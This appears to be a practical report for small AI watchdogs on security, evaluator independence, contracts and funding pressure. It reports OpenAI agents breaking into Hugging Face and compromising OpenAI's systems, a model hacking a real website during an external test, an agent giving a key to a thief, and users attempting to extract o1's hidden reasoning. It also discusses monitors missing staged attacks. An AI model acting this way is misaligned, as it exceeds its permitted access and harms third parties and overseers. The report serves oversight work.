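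Commercial hackers use similar methods. Access Now, a digital-rights group that runs a security helpline, investigated attacks on two Egyptian government critics in 2023 and 2024. One, the journalist Mostafa Al-A'sar, entered his Apple password on a fake page but stopped when his phone warned him of a login attempt from Egypt. Neither critic lost an account. In 2025 a similar attack, probably by the same hackers, succeeded against a Lebanese journalist. That year another attacker posed as a US State Department employee and persuaded Keir Giles, an expert on the Russian military, to create and send app-specific passwords, which let older mail programs skip the second login step (Citizen Lab).

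### Tampered software and infected phones

Attackers can also reach a small community through software it already uses and trusts. In March 2025, senior members of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organization based in Munich, received warnings from Google about government-backed attempts to break into their accounts. Citizen Lab found that the attackers had sent them an altered copy of an open-source Uyghur text editor with surveillance software hidden inside, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Exiled Uyghur leaders targeted in sophisticated spear phishing campaign*.

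Phone spyware can read messages before an app encrypts them, so Signal offers no protection on an infected phone. Some spyware can infect a phone without any mistake by the victim. In October 2026 researchers described how the company Discover-Tech uses the automated auctions behind online advertising to profile millions of people and then deliver spyware to chosen targets through an ad. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) concludes with high confidence that this method infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The attackers targeted at least 45 devices there in 2024 and 2025, but EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) points out that this is not a count of infections. An ad blocker partly protects against this method.

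Governments are still the typical customers for the most expensive spyware. In 2026 someone used Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests (Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026)). In December 2024 Amnesty International's Security Lab reported that Serbian police had used a simpler method, unlocking the journalist Slaviša Milanov's phone while he was at a police station and putting spyware on it. The police called the report incorrect. Staff who may have to surrender a phone at a border or a police station should travel with one that holds no source contacts.

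Criminals now account for much of the rest. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports that the phone-security company iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans of its consumer customers' iPhones in 2026, and attributed three in four of its detections to criminals seeking passwords and cryptocurrency. iVerify sells protection against such infections, and its customers are probably more worried than most people, so the rate is a poor guide to any one group's risk. But it is evidence against the idea that obscurity protects a three-person office. iVerify also found that Apple had sent no warnings to customers infected through two particular hacking kits, so a phone may be infected even if its owner has received no warning.

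### Investigators with a cover story

Hackers for hire have attacked small watchdogs before. In January 2016 Kert Davies, who ran a group that monitors the fossil fuel industry, joined a meeting in New York about how to hold Exxon Mobil accountable for climate change. About a month later he began to receive emails that looked like social media notifications. The first read, "Kert, you have 5 poke." He clicked some of the links before he became suspicious and asked his colleagues whether they were getting strange emails too (Beaumont, 2026, *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked*).

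The Israeli private investigator Aviram Azari went to prison in the United States for hiring hackers to target climate activists, critics of the German company Wirecard and others (Michigan Public, 2025). Prosecutors have also charged a second investigator, Amit Forlit, and accuse him of operations against 128 targets (John, 2025, *Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire Loses Extradition Fight In London Court*). The indictment alleges that a Washington lobbying firm that worked for a large Texas oil company commissioned the hacking, and a prosecutor said the aim was to discredit people involved in climate lawsuits (WBHM, *Private eye accused of hacking American climate activists loses U.K. extradition fight*). Forlit pleaded not guilty in April 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial*). Exxon has denied taking part in any hacking.

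The alleged scheme ran from 2012 to 2019, and the trial has not yet taken place, so even a conviction would come years too late to help the victims' campaigns. The layers between the hacker and whoever paid also make it hard for a victim to prove who was responsible. A watchdog that publicly blames a company on suspicion alone risks a defamation suit.

Other investigators work in person. In 2018 and 2019, undercover operatives approached six people connected to lawsuits against NSO Group or to research on its spyware. They secretly recorded two of them, a journalist and a lawyer, and Israeli television broadcast the footage. One target told the AP that the operatives were "looking for dirt" (Taipei Times (2019)). NSO denied involvement.

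A small group that needs money is likely to accept a meeting with a stranger who offers some. Before the meeting, the group should call the foundation or company on a number it found itself, and ask a funder it already trusts whether the person is real. Two people should attend. They can describe published work freely, but a genuine donor doesn't need to know who the group's sources are or what it will publish next. If the stranger asks what they think of a colleague, or invites an unguarded remark about a company, they should assume someone may be recording.

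### What AI changed in 2026

Tailored deception used to require a person who knew the victim's language and work. The fake ICIJ reporters sent Kuochun Hung, who runs a Taiwanese group that monitors information manipulation, a link ending in "source=chatgpt.com," which suggested that the sender was using the chatbot for research. Citizen Lab thinks the attackers may have used AI to choose targets and write messages with little supervision, partly because they made so many mistakes. Better models will make fewer of those mistakes, so staff should check requests through a second channel rather than rely on spotting clumsy English.

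Hiring hackers was already cheap before the current AI tools. Documents leaked from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, list a price of $15,000 for access to a Vietnamese traffic police website and about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry, Brown and colleagues report.

AI also finds flaws in software much faster. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had discovered large numbers of unknown security flaws. The next day, an administrator of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. A small team runs the site and often chooses speed over security. The site keeps private messages, drafts, deleted comments and reading history, and the team generally will not erase a user's data on request because that would take many months of engineering. The administrator asked users not to put highly sensitive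 information in drafts or messages, and to replace any password or API key they had ever stored there.

The administrator thought the most likely result of a breach was automated theft of passwords and keys. A commenter considered this complacent and proposed sending users a copy of their old messages and then deleting them from the site. Someone on the forum's side of the discussion put the chance of the messages being made public below 5%. That may be tolerable for most users, but it is too high a risk of permanent exposure for a watchdog's source when Signal is free. A group should therefore move any serious conversation off a forum after the first message.

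### Which defenses come first

The ranking below is a judgment of each defense's benefit per hour of staff time for a small group that uses Google accounts and iPhones. Only a few of these defenses have been measured well.

| Rank | Defense | What it mainly stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security keys or passkeys | Fake login pages | Approval of a malicious app |
| 2 | Google's Advanced Protection, plus a block on unapproved apps | Malicious apps, app-specific passwords | Infected devices |
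| 3 | Prompt updates | Attacks on flaws with a known fix | Flaws nobody has reported |
| 4 | Apple's Lockdown Mode | Some phone spyware | Phishing |
| 5 | Fewer stored records | Exposure of old material | Theft of whatever remains |
| 6 | Tested backups | Ransomware, lost or broken devices | Publication of stolen files |
| 7 | Separate devices | The spread of one infection to everything else | Mistakes on the protected device |

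Security keys have the best evidence. A 2019 study by Google and academic researchers examined more than 350,000 real attempts to take over Google accounts. In targeted attacks, a code sent by text message stopped 76% of attempts and a prompt on the user's phone stopped 90%. Google reported that no one who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during its investigation. Passkeys, which are similar credentials stored on a phone or computer, resist fake login pages in the same way. The study looked at logins, so it offers little evidence about OAuth attacks.

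Advanced Protection, a free Google program for people at high risk, helps fill that gap. It requires a key or passkey, blocks most outside apps from reading Gmail and Drive, and does not allow app-specific passwords. In an organization's account, the administrator can also require approval for every new app, as Access Now recommends. If the ICIJ reporter had clicked, a block like that could have kept the malicious app out.

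Phones, browsers and operating systems should update automatically. Part of the evidence comes from a 2014 study by Stevens Le Blond and colleagues, who examined four years of malicious emails sent to two members of an organization much like a watchdog, a group that represents a minority in China. Most of the infected documents exploited recent flaws that were already public, and they tended to get past common defenses such as antivirus software. AI has since shortened the time a group has to install the fix. For code libraries that programmers build into their own software, the LessWrong administrator advises waiting a few days before installing a new version, in case someone has tampered with it. An evaluator's engineer should follow both rules, but install a library update at once if it fixes a serious flaw.

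Lockdown Mode turns off iPhone features that spyware often exploits, such as most message attachments, but it can slow or break websites. In 2023 Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the phone of someone who worked at a Washington civil society group, and Apple's engineers confirmed that Lockdown Mode would have blocked that attack. One case doesn't show how often the setting works, but it takes only minutes to turn on. Anyone who talks to sources should use it, and other staff can turn it off if it interferes with their work.

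Keeping backups conflicts with keeping fewer records, because each backup is another copy someone can steal. Encrypting backups and deleting old ones on the group's retention schedule reduces this risk. A backup that stays connected to a computer is also vulnerable to ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. According to the LessWrong administrator, large campaigns against individuals have not so far deleted backups held by consumer backup services, but nothing technical prevents them from doing so. A group should keep at least one copy on a disconnected drive and restore a few files from it to check that it works.

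Separate devices come last because they take the most time and money, and staff tend to abandon them when they get in the way. They belong near the top for the person who handles source material. Everyone else can instead follow METR's rule of keeping work keys and files off personal machines, which is free. Evaluators that run their own servers should also list every server and API key before they buy anything, because login protection on METR's staff accounts would not have helped once a researcher's app let strangers in.

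### Notes in the company's own chatbot

Pasting interview notes into ChatGPT is especially risky for a watchdog that investigates OpenAI, because the company's staff can read chats when they look for misuse. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators describe comparing the tactics one user had discussed with activity they could find online. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes the prompt language and requests of a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts opposing American data centers while posing as Americans.

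OpenAI has a good reason to search for fake critics, since covert propaganda harms real opponents of data centers too. But the search could also lead its staff to a real critic's chats. No public evidence shows an AI company using chats to study a watchdog. The risk is that the company has access to the chats, and a watchdog could find out little about how it uses that access.

Deleting a chat gives limited protection. In 2025, OpenAI said it erased deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. A court order that year, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, suspended that practice from May until late September. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not its Enterprise and education plans or developers with zero-retention agreements. In a later ruling, a judge allowed the news organizations to obtain 20 million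 chats after OpenAI removed identifying details. Removing a user's name would not hide a source whose job and complaint appear in the text.

Using another AI company's chatbot keeps the notes away from the company under study, but the new provider can also be subpoenaed, and it competes in the same industry. A contract that forbids retention is better, though small customers may struggle to get one. The safest way to use AI on sensitive notes is to run an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, on a computer with no internet connection. Such a model may be weaker than the leading commercial ones, but it can search or summarize interview notes well enough to save time. Reading a short document takes less time than setting up the model.

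Groups can keep using commercial chatbots for public documents, grant budgets and general research. They should watch for AI features in their email, shared documents and video calls, which may process notes without anyone pasting them into a chatbot. They should be especially careful with agents that can open a whole folder, because METR's thief got the key just by asking for it. A group should not let an agent read anything it would not want a stranger to get through that agent.

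Testing is harder to keep private because a company can normally see the prompts used to test its model. An evaluator can use a separate account, enter only the test questions, and record its theories about the model's behavior only in its own files.

### A first month for five people

Suppose a group has a director, two investigators, an engineer who runs model tests and an office manager. Its staff use Google accounts, iPhones and laptops that the group owns. They have one month before a new project starts. The hours and prices are illustrative.

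| Week | Task | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up two security keys per person, one of them a spare to leave at home | 7.5 | $500 |
| 1 | Turn on Advanced Protection and block unapproved apps | 4 | $0 |
| 2 | List every server, public page and API key, close unused ones and add spending alerts | 12 | $0 |
| 2 | Set all devices to update automatically and remove unused software | 5 | $0 |
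| 2 | Turn on Lockdown Mode and adjust it for sites that break | 2.5 | $0 |
| 3 | Delete records that are past the retention schedule | 10 | $0 |
| 3 | Back up to two encrypted drives and restore some files as a test | 6 | $200 |
| 3 | Set up an offline laptop for source material | 4 | $600 |
| 4 | Practice responding to a fake funder and a stolen key | 5 | $0 |
| 4 | Write a one-page plan for a break-in | 3 | $0 |
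| 4 | Pay an outside technician to check the settings, six hours at $150 | 0 | $900 |
| | Total | 59 | $2,200 |

The plan takes about 7% of the group's working time for the month. If the staff can spare only a dozen hours, they should do the two tasks in week 1, which take 11.5 hours and cost $500. The engineer's list comes next, since a forgotten server can undo much of the other work. That task is also the most likely to overrun, especially if staff have been creating accounts with their own credit cards.

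The director and the office manager should both have administrator rights, so that a lost key or a resignation doesn't lock everyone out. Before anyone deletes records in week 3, the director checks with a lawyer that no litigation hold applies. One encrypted drive stays in the office and the other goes somewhere safe off-site. Neither drive should hold the names of sources unless the group has decided it cannot work without them.

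For the practice session, a friend of the group emails the office manager, posing as a foundation program officer, offers $50,000 and asks for a short list of current investigations. The office manager should find the foundation's number independently and call it. Then the engineer announces that someone has stolen an API key, and the others work through METR's steps using the written plan: cut off access, copy the machine, replace the keys, tell the company, and only then wipe anything. If nobody knows which company to call or who can cancel the key, the staff add the names and phone numbers to the plan that afternoon and print it, because they may not be able to trust their computers during a real incident.

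## How can evaluators stay independent of companies that control their access?

An evaluator can't test an unreleased model or read a company's internal records without the company's permission. The company can withdraw that permission, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh finding puts its next project at risk. Critics who use only public documents and ordinary accounts have more freedom but see much less.

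An evaluator that refuses fees, as METR does, can still depend on a company for computing credits. During one investigation in the summer of 2026, METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits in six days, equal to about 5% of its total spending in 2024. An evaluator can limit the problem by settling before the work starts what it may publish, and by telling readers what it could not see or say.

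### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, under contract to METR, worked in OpenAI's offices. The initial agreement was for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data, and they worked there for six days in total.

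On the first two visits, the evaluators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader search before the third visit brought the total to about 1,300. The evaluators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request internal data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

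Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a smaller part in the incident. OpenAI had to switch off safety filters that interfered with the work, and it raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold.

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material came from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then, which fits what the investigators saw. But this scope excluded similar behavior that had begun in training in May, as well as the agents' continued compromises of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

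The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the test its agents were taking had contributed to their misbehavior. This was a fair question, but the answer could shift some blame to the people who wrote the test. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned fixes were adequate.

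OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Citing intellectual property, it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and marked them as such. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

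The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't check the redactions, so they have to take METR's word, but METR would lose a great deal if the statement proved false. The statement can't cover anything OpenAI never showed the investigators.

The investigators knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. In an unusually frank footnote, they wrote that this pressure affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

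Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some said nobody should call an investigation independent when the company can redact the report, stop the credits and decline to invite the investigators back. They wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. They also objected to using an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI's agents, because that method would fail if models ever covered for one another.

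The case for accepting such terms is that the public would otherwise have had only the company's account. Forlini (2026) compares the two reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The outside report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, and OpenAI's left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. One of the investigators' seven questions concerned prompts. OpenAI said METR and Redwood's work had informed its analysis, but the two firms did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so their involvement is not an endorsement of it.

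The critics could list the limits so precisely because METR had secured the right to publish them. METR's answers to the seven questions deserve considerable trust, but the report does not show that OpenAI had no other problems, because OpenAI had a say in where the investigators could look.

### Keeping a company's secrets

Companies will show evaluators trade secrets only if they expect the secrets to stay private. A leak from one evaluator would give every company a reason to refuse access to the others. Some of the material, such as a way around a model's safeguards, could also be used to hurt people if it got out.

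METR has published an outline of its confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels, ranging from public information to information that only the few people who need it can see. The strictest level covers who made an unreleased model, what it can do and when METR is testing it. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which one it is, and they call the company the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on an evaluation can use the model or read its answers, and they work from a separate private copy of METR's analysis code.

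The policy also lists easy mistakes. A calendar entry can show a company's name on the screen outside a meeting room. Staff should not bet on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. They should not confirm that METR lacks access to a particular model, because if they always did so when it was true, people could infer access whenever they declined to answer. New employees practice with mock questioning, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. A three-person group can copy the codenames, the calendar rule and a standard reply to awkward questions for free. The rules still depend on people following them, as the confidential material in METR's public database showed in May.

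This discretion limits what staff can say publicly. METR tells them to comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information, so an employee who has seen something alarming in an unreleased model can't hint at it in an interview. Staff may point out that a lab's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official statements they should not say that no lab comes close to a given capability.

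Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model due for release in three days gives reliable instructions for making a biological weapon. A public warning might stop the release, but it would breach the evaluator's contract and tell would-be attackers what to look for. Saying nothing would keep the company on schedule but put the public at risk.

The evaluator and the company need to agree in advance on whom the evaluator can call. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which covers evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's, recommends taking findings first to a named senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body. Government would be the last resort, though the paper acknowledges that companies may not accept this while assessments are voluntary. A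 contract could add deadlines, so that, for example, the evaluator would call the senior employee on Tuesday, the board on Wednesday and the government on Thursday.

Charnock and colleagues also want contracts to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights and protect them from retaliation by the company or their own employer. These terms matter because the whistleblower protections in laws such as California's SB 53 mainly cover a developer's own staff.

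An evaluator can often publish its judgment without revealing the confidential information behind it. For example, Anthropic gave METR non-public material about whether its models could dangerously automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* then publicly stated that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

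Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its model on them. In August 2026 AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not see. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot combined redacted code with hardware checks to keep each side's assets hidden from the other. Both sides still had to trust parts of the system that depended on Google, so the method reduces an evaluator's dependence on the company but does not end it.

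### Testing without an invitation

Many small groups have no agreement with the company beyond the terms of service for an ordinary paid account. Those terms usually forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which both criminals and safety testers try to do.

In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again when he opened a new account and published more results. It also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to infringe copyright could face legal action. In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to cut off users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, ran a Mozilla program that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems.

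In March 2024 more than a hundred researchers and others signed an open letter that asked AI companies for a safe harbor against lawsuits and account closures. In the paper behind the letter, Shayne Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet the testers, so that companies would not choose their own critics. They also proposed a way to appeal a suspension.

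*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that testers would be protected only if they followed published rules of engagement, reported flaws responsibly, and neither took nor misused sensitive data. Conduct that broke other laws would stay unprotected. If a company disputed that a tester had met these conditions, someone would have to decide afterward.

That last provision is a weakness for small groups, because a company could close an account before the dispute was settled, and a group with little money might not be able to see the dispute through. A practical safe harbor would keep the account open, or at least preserve its data, until someone outside the company had ruled on the dispute.

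Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditors, who typically have far less money than the companies they audit, may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit if a bad report hurts the company's share price. But protecting auditors too broadly could leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow protection.

A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect a tester from claims by others. In July 2026, the security firm Irregular was testing OpenAI models on a simulated hacking exercise and had mistakenly left the system connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, which a model then broke into. A tester under the UK government's AI Security Institute might have been equally exposed to a claim, because models there also acted outside the intended boundary. OpenAI, which described both incidents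 (OpenAI, 2026), said it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on scope, when it allows internet access and how testers report incidents. Evaluators will probably face tighter rules as a result, which would be partly justified.

Even without a law requiring it, companies can publish permission to test, a channel for reporting flaws and a promise not to retaliate. Several AI companies already promise in their disclosure policies not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith. Those promises are better suited to website bugs than to tests that get a model to give dangerous answers, so a group should ask in writing whether its planned tests are covered and keep the reply.

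The largest promises of access in 2026 concern invited evaluators, so they do not help an uninvited evaluator whose account a company has closed. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to continuously hosting outside evaluators, with desks, company laptops and access similar to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access.

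### What to put in the contract

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, which OpenAI published in November 2025, includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Evaluators may use their results for noncommercial research, but they must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval first. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to respond. The contract's terms are confidential, and so is anything an evaluator learns by using an unreleased model.

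OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has cleared reports by the evaluators METR, Irregular and Apollo Research. This can work well when the company cooperates. The risk to independence is greatest for models the company never releases, because their outputs may stay confidential long after the test. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

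A weak clause on the right to publish might read:

> The Evaluator may publish its results after the Company has approved them in writing.

A strong one, which draws on the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues, might read:

> The Evaluator will send the Company a draft and may publish 21 days later. In the first 14 days the Company may correct factual errors and ask the Evaluator to remove trade secrets, unfixed security flaws, legally privileged material and other parties' confidential information. The Company may not have a finding removed because it is unfavorable. The Evaluator will mark each removal, give the reason for it, and state whether it affects the conclusions. If the parties disagree, a lawyer whom both have named in advance will decide within seven days. If the Company does not reply, the Evaluator may publish the draft unchanged.

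Suppose an evaluator stages 60 attacks on a system meant to catch misbehaving AI agents, and the system misses 18. Under the weak clause, the company can keep asking for more time, without ever refusing permission, until it has replaced the system and the result is out of date. Under the strong clause, the company can withhold details of how the attacks worked, but the evaluator still publishes the 18-of-60 result within three weeks. This clause is risky for the company because the lawyer might misjudge what counts as a trade secret, and some companies will refuse it.

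A compromise is to let the company block publication of the findings but not hide that the review took place. The evaluator could still publish the review's purpose and dates. Readers would learn little from this, and some might mistake it for approval, so the evaluator should also have the right to say that the company blocked publication of the findings.

Rules that limit what a company may redact need someone to enforce them. Amodei's proposal, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, would let a company remove security-sensitive, privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential material, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover almost any bad news about a product. METR (2026) tested such labels in its March review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, checking whether the stated reason fit each of Anthropic's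 five redactions. It accepted the removals but noted that one passage labeled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. An evaluator can do this only if it sees the unredacted text and is allowed to comment on the removals.

Evaluators can easily overlook the need for notice before access ends while relations with the company are good. The contract could require 30 days' written notice with reasons, and allow immediate suspension only for a specific security problem. It should also let the evaluator finish tests under way and keep the records that support its findings. Short visits can easily leave work unfinished. Once METR's investigators had the full data, they could not repeat some experiments from their earlier visits to OpenAI. An evaluator that loses access just after sending a critical draft could not run new tests to answer the company's objections.

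A non-retaliation clause should bar the company from suing evaluators, closing their accounts or excluding them from future work because of a good-faith finding. Exclusion is the hardest of these to prove, since a company can always say it needed someone with other skills, so the company should give written reasons if it drops an evaluator within a year of a critical report. The clause should also cover employees who answer the evaluator's questions, given the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR.

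OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on results. Every evaluator should insist on at least that condition. But an evaluator that expects another contract next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. It helps to take payment in advance, disclose the amount and any credits, and cap the share of income from any one company. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose conditions Charnock and colleagues cite, also wants evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess and to keep full editorial control. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on the company it is judging. The money would still come from the industry, and the fund's managers could also favor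 agreeable evaluators.

The parties must also decide what happens if a court demands the evaluator's files. Under OpenAI's excerpts, the recipient may disclose what the law requires, but must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. These terms are reasonable, but they could leave a small nonprofit paying lawyers to protect a rich company's secrets. Because the deadline for objecting to a subpoena is short, the contract should require the evaluator to notify the company within two working days, where the law allows. It should also require the company to pay for protecting its own information, but should not let the company direct the evaluator's response about the evaluator's sources or other clients. The evaluator can also keep fewer files by reading documents on the company's machines and taking away only what it needs for its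 report.

A small group will seldom get every clause it wants. It should hold out for the right to describe the terms, because this is a small concession for the company and lets readers discount the findings if the other terms are bad. If the company refuses, the group should decline the work, because the company could use the group's name to reassure the public while nobody outside knew what the group had been allowed to examine. One evaluator's refusal may only send the company to a more compliant rival, so shared minimum conditions like the Forum's matter more than any clause a single group negotiates.

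## How can money, tax status and visas be used to put pressure on critics?

Good contract terms are of little use to an evaluator that can't pay its staff. Every small group depends on other people's decisions about its grants, its tax exemption and, often, its foreign employees' right to stay in the country. Someone who wants to weaken the group can try to influence those decisions without answering its criticism. The harm is often unintended, as when a large funder changes its priorities.

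### Dependence on a few funders

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures gave through Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Stephen McAleese estimated in a 2023 overview of the field's funding that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants that year came to about $46 million. Good Ventures' share may have changed as the field has grown. Groups that work on consumer harm or discrimination rely more on general foundations, and comparable figures for them are hard to find.

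Todd also noted that Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. A grantee can lose its main funder this way without having done anything wrong.

Restricted grants, which a group may spend only on a named project, make the problem worse. A watchdog with $200,000 in the bank for a study of chatbots can't use that money to answer a subpoena. Unrestricted money, also called general support, is worth more to a group under attack than a larger restricted grant.

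Suppose a watchdog spends $600,000 a year, or $50,000 a month. One foundation provides 60% of its income, a second 20%, a third 10%, and small donors the rest. If the largest funder leaves without notice, the watchdog will be $30,000 short each month.

| Situation after the largest funder leaves | Usable savings | Monthly gap | Months until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | $0 | $30,000 | 0 |
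| Six-month reserve | $300,000 | $30,000 | 10 |
| Six-month reserve, half of it restricted | $150,000 | $30,000 | 5 |
| Six-month reserve, and the second funder leaves too | $300,000 | $40,000 | 7.5 |
| Six-month reserve, and the group cuts spending by a quarter | $300,000 | $17,500 | 17 |

If its largest funder leaves, the group misses its first payroll unless it has a reserve. A $300,000 reserve gives it ten months to find new money, but a $99,000 subpoena response, like the one estimated earlier for a group that keeps all its email, would cut that to under seven. The group would need ten years to build this reserve by saving 5% of its budget each year. A grant agreement that requires the largest funder to give six months' notice is worth $180,000 to the group if the funder leaves, and it costs the funder little otherwise.

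Relying on a few funders can also affect a group's tax status. A US charity usually counts as a public charity if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public, and money from any one individual or private foundation counts toward that third only up to 2% of total support. In the example, the three foundations count for 6% and the small donors for 10%, so the group reaches only 16%. It might still qualify by showing that it actively seeks wider support, and new charities have five years before the test applies. A group that fails the test becomes a private foundation, which must make its large donors' names public and can do almost no lobbying.

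### Money from the companies

The OpenAI Foundation may not be a dependable replacement for a lost funder, because it shares all but one of its board members with OpenAI's business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it has pledged $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience", which could include some of the work evaluators do. But because it is legally a public charity, it doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, as most large foundations must. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be about $6.5 billion a year.

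Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, presents this as a strength, arguing that commercial success will pay for philanthropy. For a watchdog funded by the foundation, it is a conflict of interest, because a report that lowered OpenAI's value would also reduce its funder's wealth.

There is some evidence that the foundation tolerates critics. PICO California, a community-organizing network that belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, received $450,000 in general support. Its director said the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond the normal rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. A first grant is weak evidence, though, because pressure usually comes at renewal. Some observers called a separate $2 million program for research on AI harms "grantwashing". A group that investigates OpenAI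 should refuse the foundation's money, and one that works on other companies should take no more than it could lose without layoffs.

### Letters and speeches

Most US government pressure on AI's critics in 2026 consisted of requests and public attacks. In June three Republican members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI's director and two White House advisers about foreign campaigns against American AI, and asked for a briefing by June 18 (Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*). In a July 21 letter, six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate "foreign-linked organizations, advocacy groups, or nonprofit entities" that break disclosure laws while trying to influence AI policy (Office of Rep. Lance Gooden, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton made a similar request about opposition to data centers.

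Foreign propaganda on the subject exists, as OpenAI's report on fake American opponents of data centers showed. But both House letters rely on reports by one think tank, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, so they aren't independent findings. According to Gizmodo, one of the institute's reports counted Senator Bernie Sanders as part of the Chinese campaign because he hosted a panel with two professors from China.

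The lawmakers' main target is Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman based in China who funds left-wing groups, some of which oppose AI infrastructure. He has denied taking instructions from any government. Prosecutors seem to have gone beyond letters in his case, since Gooden's office cites a June Fox News report that a grand jury was examining his funding.

In September several officials attacked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and has many followers in AI safety. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, placed groups with ties to the movement in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. The administration argues that such groups would make the United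 States fall behind China. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider worry about AI before it leads to legislation.

The officials are right that donors with ties to effective altruism have paid for much AI safety work. One of those donors, Open Philanthropy, also reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The speeches have no legal force, but they can make a cautious foundation or university avoid any group those donors fund, whatever the group thinks of effective altruism.

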